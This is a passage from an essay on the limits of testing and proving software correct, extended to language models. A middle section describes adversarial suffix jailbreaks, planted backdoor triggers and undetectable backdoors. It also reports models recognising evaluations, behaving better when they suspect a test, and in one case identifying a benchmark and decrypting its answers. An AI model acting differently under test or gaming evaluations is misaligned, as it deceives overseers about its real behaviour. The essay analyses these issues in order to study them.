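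Few engineers would dispute that exhaustive testing is hopeless, but Symons and Horner make the more controversial claim that sampling can't help either. Conventional statistics assumes that errors follow a random variable, a quantity that takes its values with definite probabilities, and they hold that if-then statements give no assurance of this. In a later paper, *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents*, they answer the objection that statistics applies to any system. A program might contain one part whose errors follow a distribution and another whose errors follow none, and a sample could come entirely from the first part without the tester ever knowing.

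This seems to confuse where the faults are in a program with how often its users meet a failure. The randomness comes from the tester, who draws the inputs at random. Once the program and the standard of correctness are fixed, each possible input either produces a failure or doesn't, and the chance of drawing a failing one is the combined probability of all the failing inputs, however irregularly they are scattered. If the inputs have a limited length, there are finitely many of them, so this total always exists. The chance that her sample misses every failing input is exactly (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A program with 10<sup>30</sup> paths that fails on one input in 100 has the same 1.8 per cent chance of passing 400 tests as the model.

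Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, made this point in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They grant that a program doesn't wear out and is simply correct or incorrect, but argue that it receives an unpredictable sequence of inputs from its environment, so its failures occur at random even though its code never changes.

In *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (2019), Symons and Horner consider running a program for a long time and analysing the errors that occur. They argue that the resulting statistics describe the behaviour observed in that period, not the software itself. They are right in the narrower sense that a clean run doesn't reveal which paths contain the remaining faults, or whether there is one fault or fifty. Testers can still put an upper limit on how often a program fails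 without knowing where its faults are.

Angius (2014), in *Computational idealizations in software intensive science*, accepts the main argument of the 2014 paper but denies that the problem is special to software. He argues that nobody can test every path through a program, but physicists also rely on laws of nature without being able to check every instance. He also points to static analysis and model checking, a method described below, as ways to examine errors without running every path. Symons and Horner agreed that both methods work within limits, but replied that static analysers cannot determine values that depend on running the program, and that model checking establishes facts about a model of the software instead of the software itself.

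Primiero is more sympathetic in *On the ontology of the computing process*. He treats the number of paths as a measure of how uncertain a program's outcome is, and says that how trustworthy the program is depends on how well it is specified. A designer can never foresee every circumstance in which a program will run, so every specification is incomplete. He thinks this problem is becoming more pressing with machine learning, where statistical correlations replace deduction.

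Newman's reply, in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, is the most practical. He writes that checking every path is "an impossible feat, but unnecessary in well architected software". If the 1,000-line program consists of ten independent parts of 100 lines, each part has ten if-then statements and 1,024 paths, so testing every path in every part takes 10,240 tests instead of 10<sup>30</sup>. But the parts must really be independent. Newman cites a study of a large, long-lived system in which faults spanning several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as faults in a single component, and were six to eight times more likely to persist from one release to the next. The OpenBSD crash was a fault of a similar kind. Even so, programs can be tested this way, while nobody knows how to divide a language model into ten parts and test each one separately.

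### Engineers already sample programs

John Musa, a software engineer at Bell Labs, popularised testing against an operational profile, the distribution of inputs that a system meets in real use. Suppose a bank's customers use its program to check balances (90 per cent of requests), transfer money (9 per cent) and change addresses (1 per cent). Testers who follow the profile draw their tests in those proportions. If one transfer in 1,000 fails and everything else works, the program will fail about one test in 11,000, which is also the failure rate customers will experience.

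At IBM in the 1980s, Harlan Mills and his colleagues based a development method called Cleanroom on this idea. Programmers checked their code by reasoning about it instead of debugging it by running it. A separate team then tested the code on inputs drawn from its expected use and calculated how reliable it was. The international safety standard IEC 61508 also highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at the most demanding safety level, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

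But the same standard states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability, and Butler and Finelli show why. Aircraft designers want a probability of failure of about one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. Testers running a single copy of the system would expect to wait 1.1 million years for a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

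Butler and Finelli also reject two ways around this. One is to extrapolate from how a program's reliability improves during debugging. In an earlier experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after its first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after its sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

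One way to make software more reliable is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails on one input in 10,000, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in 100 million. But if a tenth of each version's failures come from a mistake that all three share, the voting system fails on about one input in 100,000, more than 300 times as often. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence at the levels of reliability that matter. Developers who use one model to check another's answers also rely on independence, and models trained on similar text probably share many mistakes.

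Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion, and one of their results applies well beyond aircraft. If a system has run for *t* hours without failing, and nobody had any prior reason to favour one failure rate over another, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the next ten hours but only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. A clean record therefore supports confident predictions only over periods much shorter than the record itself. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

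Modest reliability is enough for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing is feasible for a system that receives very few inputs and can process each one quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to even the aircraft standard would take only about 16 days. A flight controller, by contrast, receives at least ten inputs every second.

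### What the sceptics can keep of their premise

Sampling tests can give a statistical guarantee for code too, but sceptics can argue that the guarantee is easier to obtain for a chatbot. Each new conversation normally begins with the model in the same state, so testers can treat conversations as separate samples. Many programs instead run for months and accumulate a history. Windows 95 could freeze after running for 49.7 days, because its millisecond counter reached its limit of 2<sup>32</sup> and restarted from zero. No number of one-day tests would have exposed this fault. A chatbot that remembers its users also accumulates a history, so it loses some of this advantage.

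Developers of popular chatbots also have a very large supply of realistic inputs. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when the flattering GPT-4o appeared. If each had sent ten messages a week, ChatGPT would have answered 3 billion in a little over four days. In principle, its developer could have used those answers to rule out failures more frequent than one in a billion.

The answers are hard to judge. Suppose another model reads all 3 billion and wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000. Somebody must then review 3 million false alarms, which at a minute each would take about 28 working years. Missed bad answers weaken the limit on the failure rate. If the judge overlooks half of them, 2,995 tests without a reported failure rule out only failure rates of 1 in 500 or higher. If it overlooks all the bad answers of one type, as thumbs-up ratings did with flattery, the tests place no limit on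 that type. An automatic tool can detect illegal memory accesses in a program far more reliably, so the sceptics' advantage in gathering samples comes with a disadvantage in scoring them.

### Inputs that ordinary users never send

A statistical limit on the failure rate applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. No legitimate program misstates the length of a heartbeat message, so OpenSSL could have passed billions of tests drawn from ordinary traffic despite the Heartbleed bug. Attackers choose their inputs, so they can send one whenever they want, even if it has only a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring naturally.

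Testers can also sample from a distribution other than normal use, as fuzzing does. Normal use rarely triggered Heartbleed, but if testers had filled in the length field of a 20-byte heartbeat request at random, 65,534 of the 65,536 possible values would have been false, and almost every test would have triggered the leak. But if a program misbehaves only when it receives one particular sequence of 16 bytes, a billion random tests a second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years to find it.

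Language models have both kinds of weakness. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used an automated search to find strings of odd-looking text that made models comply with harmful requests when added to the end of them. No ordinary user would type such a string, so sampling real conversations would reveal almost nothing about the danger. Souly and colleagues' poisoned models likewise behaved normally until a prompt contained the planted trigger. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains certain kinds of model can alter them so that no efficient test will distinguish them from clean ones. Cryptographers can hide a trigger in a deliberately obfuscated program in much the same way.

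Source code and trained models differ in what developers can do after discovering an attack. OpenSSL's programmers added a comparison that rejects every false length, including those nobody had tried. Training a model to resist a list of hostile strings will probably make it resist similar strings, but developers have to test new ones to find out how far the improvement extends.

### When the use or the system changes

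The bank's program fails on about one request in 11,000 when transfers make up 9 per cent of requests. If the bank advertises free transfers and their share rises to half, the failure rate becomes one in 2,000, even though the code is unchanged. The earlier tests were sound, but they sampled a pattern of use that no longer exists. The same can happen to a trained model. D'Amour and colleagues' fifty image classifiers show that a good score in one setting may barely predict the score in another.

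If testers had recorded results separately for each type of request, they could recalculate the rate for the new mixture. That works for a bank with three types of request, but a chatbot has an open-ended range of uses, so its testers can reweight only the categories they recorded.

Changing the system also undermines the limit. Butler and Finelli point out that testers who correct a program after a failure are then testing a different program, so strictly the count starts again from zero. In practice, a programmer who changes the code for transfers can often show that the code for balances never uses the altered lines, so the evidence about balances still stands. But retraining a model usually changes weights that contribute to everything it does. All ten of Chen and colleagues' automated repairs caused a loss of instruction-following, which is a good reason to repeat the old tests as well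 as run new ones.

### Tests that a system can recognise

The sampling calculation also assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. For several years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that behaved differently during emissions tests. Regulators ran these tests in a laboratory, where a car on rollers follows a standard pattern of speeds. Software in the engine controller detected a test from signs such as how the speed changed over time and whether the steering wheel moved. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

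No number of laboratory tests would have revealed this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on real roads, so the discovery came from sampling actual use, not from reading code. Moritz Contag and colleagues later studied the controllers' firmware and, in 2017, described the conditions that the software checked. They then built a tool that searched about 900 firmware images and found a potential cheating device in more than 400. Regulators could have learned all this earlier by obtaining and studying the software, but knowing that the cheating existed made the search much easier.

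Language models can also distinguish tests from real use at least some of the time, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked whether each was a test. They scored the answers by how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, below the human baseline of 0.92.

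Evidence suggests that recognising a test sometimes changes a model's behaviour. When an automated auditor tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025, the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of conversations. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model behaved worse in some cases. The same month, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that training had greatly reduced covert misbehaviour in two OpenAI models. But the trained models' reasoning also more often mentioned being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this reasoning accounted for part of the improvement.

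Measurements from 2026 suggest that models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic reported that in about 29 per cent of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview at least privately considered that it might be in a test, a finding based partly on the model's internal activity. Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while answering 1,266 difficult questions that required web searches, twice concluded that it was taking a test, identified which one, and decrypted the answers.

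Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of the situations it classifies as real use and never in those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies nine tests out of ten, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.2 per cent. If it almost never classifies real use as a test, the failure rate in real use will be nearly 2 per cent. More tests of the same kind will make the testers more confident in their estimate, but it will still be about a tenth of the rate in real use.

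In both cases the remedy is to make tests indistinguishable from real use, or to sample real use directly. The main difference is in what investigators can find out afterwards. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test detector, so it was at a specific place in the code, it had defined triggers, and identifiable people were responsible for it. Regulators could require new software without it. Nobody wrote a test detector into a language model, but the model was trained on a lot of text about AI testing and may infer from an implausible story or an overly neat moral dilemma that it is being tested. Suppressing the internal activity linked to this suspicion is a promising substitute for deleting a detector, but researchers can't yet be sure that they have found all of it.

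### What a proof can cover

Unlike a sample, a proof can cover whole classes of inputs at once. A reader reasons informally in the same way when checking the length comparison that fixed Heartbleed.

Such reasoning is limited because, as Alan Turing proved in the 1930s, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. In the early 1950s, Henry Rice extended this result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or all lack. For example, no tool can always tell whether a program ever deletes a file. If such a tool existed, we could add a line that deletes a file to the end of any program that deletes nothing. The new program would delete a file exactly when the original stops, so the tool would solve Turing's problem.

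Rice's theorem rules out a tool that gives the right answer about the behavior of every program. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, using tools that sometimes give no definite answer. Frama-C, for example, warns about code that may be harmless. The theorem also complicates the case for a legibility gap, because it applies to programs but not to a neural network of fixed size with a limited number of possible inputs. Someone could in principle check every input to such a network, but in practice there are far too many.

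Symons and Horner argue separately, in their 2019 paper, that no method can verify all software. They reason that any specification involving arithmetic has infinitely many mathematical interpretations, and since each takes some time to check, checking them all would take forever. But this assumes that each interpretation must be checked individually. Mathematicians prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even without examining the infinitely many pairs, and a good proof about a program covers its cases in the same way. Symons and Horner accept that probably no practitioner is looking for the universal method they rule out.

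In model checking, engineers describe a system as a set of states and moves between them, and a tool determines whether any sequence of moves can break a stated rule. If one can, the tool usually produces that sequence. Engineers have verified hardware circuits with at least 10<sup>50</sup> states in this way. The tools can handle this many states because a short formula can describe an enormous set of them, just as "all even numbers" describes infinitely many numbers. One project found that design errors in a control system meant to help buildings withstand earthquakes would have made them less resistant.

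### The price of a proved kernel

The best-known proof about a sizeable program concerns seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C do only what its specification allows. It follows that the kernel never crashes or reads past the end of a block of memory, whatever requests it receives. No amount of testing could have established that the C code has no faults of this kind.

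In their proof, Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler was correct, that the hardware worked as described, and that about 600 lines of assembly code were right. Klein and other researchers later extended the proof to the compiled program for some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler. But the proof still didn't cover everything. For example, an attacker may learn secrets by measuring how long operations take, and the original specification didn't cover timing.

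Testing found 16 defects before the proof of the C code began, and the proof found another 144. The team spent about 2.2 person-years designing and writing the kernel and about 20 person-years on the proof, including nine on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The proof was about 200,000 lines long. At the same effort per line of kernel code, proving the 20 million lines of the Linux kernel would take about 46,000 person-years. The real figure would probably be higher, since the seL4 team designed its kernel to make the proof possible and Linux's developers had other priorities.

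### Proofs that language models write

Language models may reduce the effort of proving programs correct. In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a collection of 12,504 formal specifications and asked widely available models to write a program for each, together with a proof that it met the specification. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 per cent in Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct, and 27 per cent in Lean, a proof system that mathematicians also use. The tasks differed between languages, so the percentages aren't a fair comparison. Most of the programs were closer to textbook exercises than to operating systems.

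In February 2026, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described a more realistic example. A colleague had used Claude to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The result included a proof that decompressing any compressed data returns the original.

People can rely on such a proof without trusting the model or understanding how it found the proof, because a small program checks each step mechanically and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. A wrong guess wastes some computing time but does no harm. The checker is an even better oracle than the tools that detect illegal memory accesses, because it also certifies the absence of a fault.

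The remaining risk is in the specification. Suppose somebody asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a model could prove that it does. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. That omission is easy to see, but others are less obvious. For example, a proof that decompression restores the original data doesn't cover how the program handles a corrupted file, and somebody has to notice this. Reading a specification of a few pages is still a much smaller task than reading all the code.

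### Proofs about neural networks

Proofs about networks follow the same logic and quickly become harder. One approach is to calculate the range of values each unit can take, much as Frama-C does for the variables in a program. For example, a tiny network might take one input *x* between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit passes on *x*, another passes on *x* − 0.1, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0.1, and the goal is to prove that it is always positive.

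The ranges alone don't show this. The first unit lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.3 and 0.5, so the output must lie between 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. This range is too wide because the calculation treats the units as independent, when both depend on the same *x*. Splitting the input into four equal ranges solves the problem, because the calculation then puts the output between 0.05 and 0.15 in each. But a network with ten inputs would need more than a million pieces if each input required four, and a small photograph has over 100,000 inputs. Better tools track how units depend on one another and split only where they must. Even so, Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the general problem for networks of this type is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in computing time in the worst cases.

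Katz and colleagues applied their own tool to experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 internal units and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. They proved, for example, that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, a particular output never exceeds a fixed value. These are real specifications, and the proofs cover every input in the regions they describe. The proofs were possible because the networks had few inputs, each with a clear physical meaning.

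Later tools can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but they usually prove something much narrower. A typical proof shows that no tiny change to the pixels of one particular photograph can alter its label. It doesn't show that the label is right, or apply to any other photograph.

In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues combined sampling with proof. Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a share *q* of the votes, no change to the image smaller than σ × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*q*) can alter the outcome, where Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and a share of 84 per cent, the limit is about 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Testers estimate the share from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty.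 On a standard set of photographs, the method classified 49 per cent correctly with a guarantee against any change smaller than 0.5. A change of 0.5 is small. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 numbers in such an image, it would alter each by about a third of the smallest step in an ordinary picture file.

Nothing comparable exists for the behaviour people worry about in language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible prompts of ten tokens, the same as the number of states in the circuits that engineers have verified, so the number of cases is not the only obstacle. Engineers designed the circuits with a regular structure, which lets a short formula describe a huge set of states, and they could state exactly what the circuits must do. No one can yet describe the set of prompts on which a model would advise someone to commit a crime, and "advise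 someone to commit a crime" is not a numerical condition that a tool could check.

Understanding a network better could help with the structural part of this problem. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues trained very small language models to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved lower limits on the models' accuracy. The crudest proof consisted of running the model on every possible list. Shorter proofs used the researchers' explanation of how the weights produced the answer, and more accurate explanations gave limits closer to the model's real accuracy.
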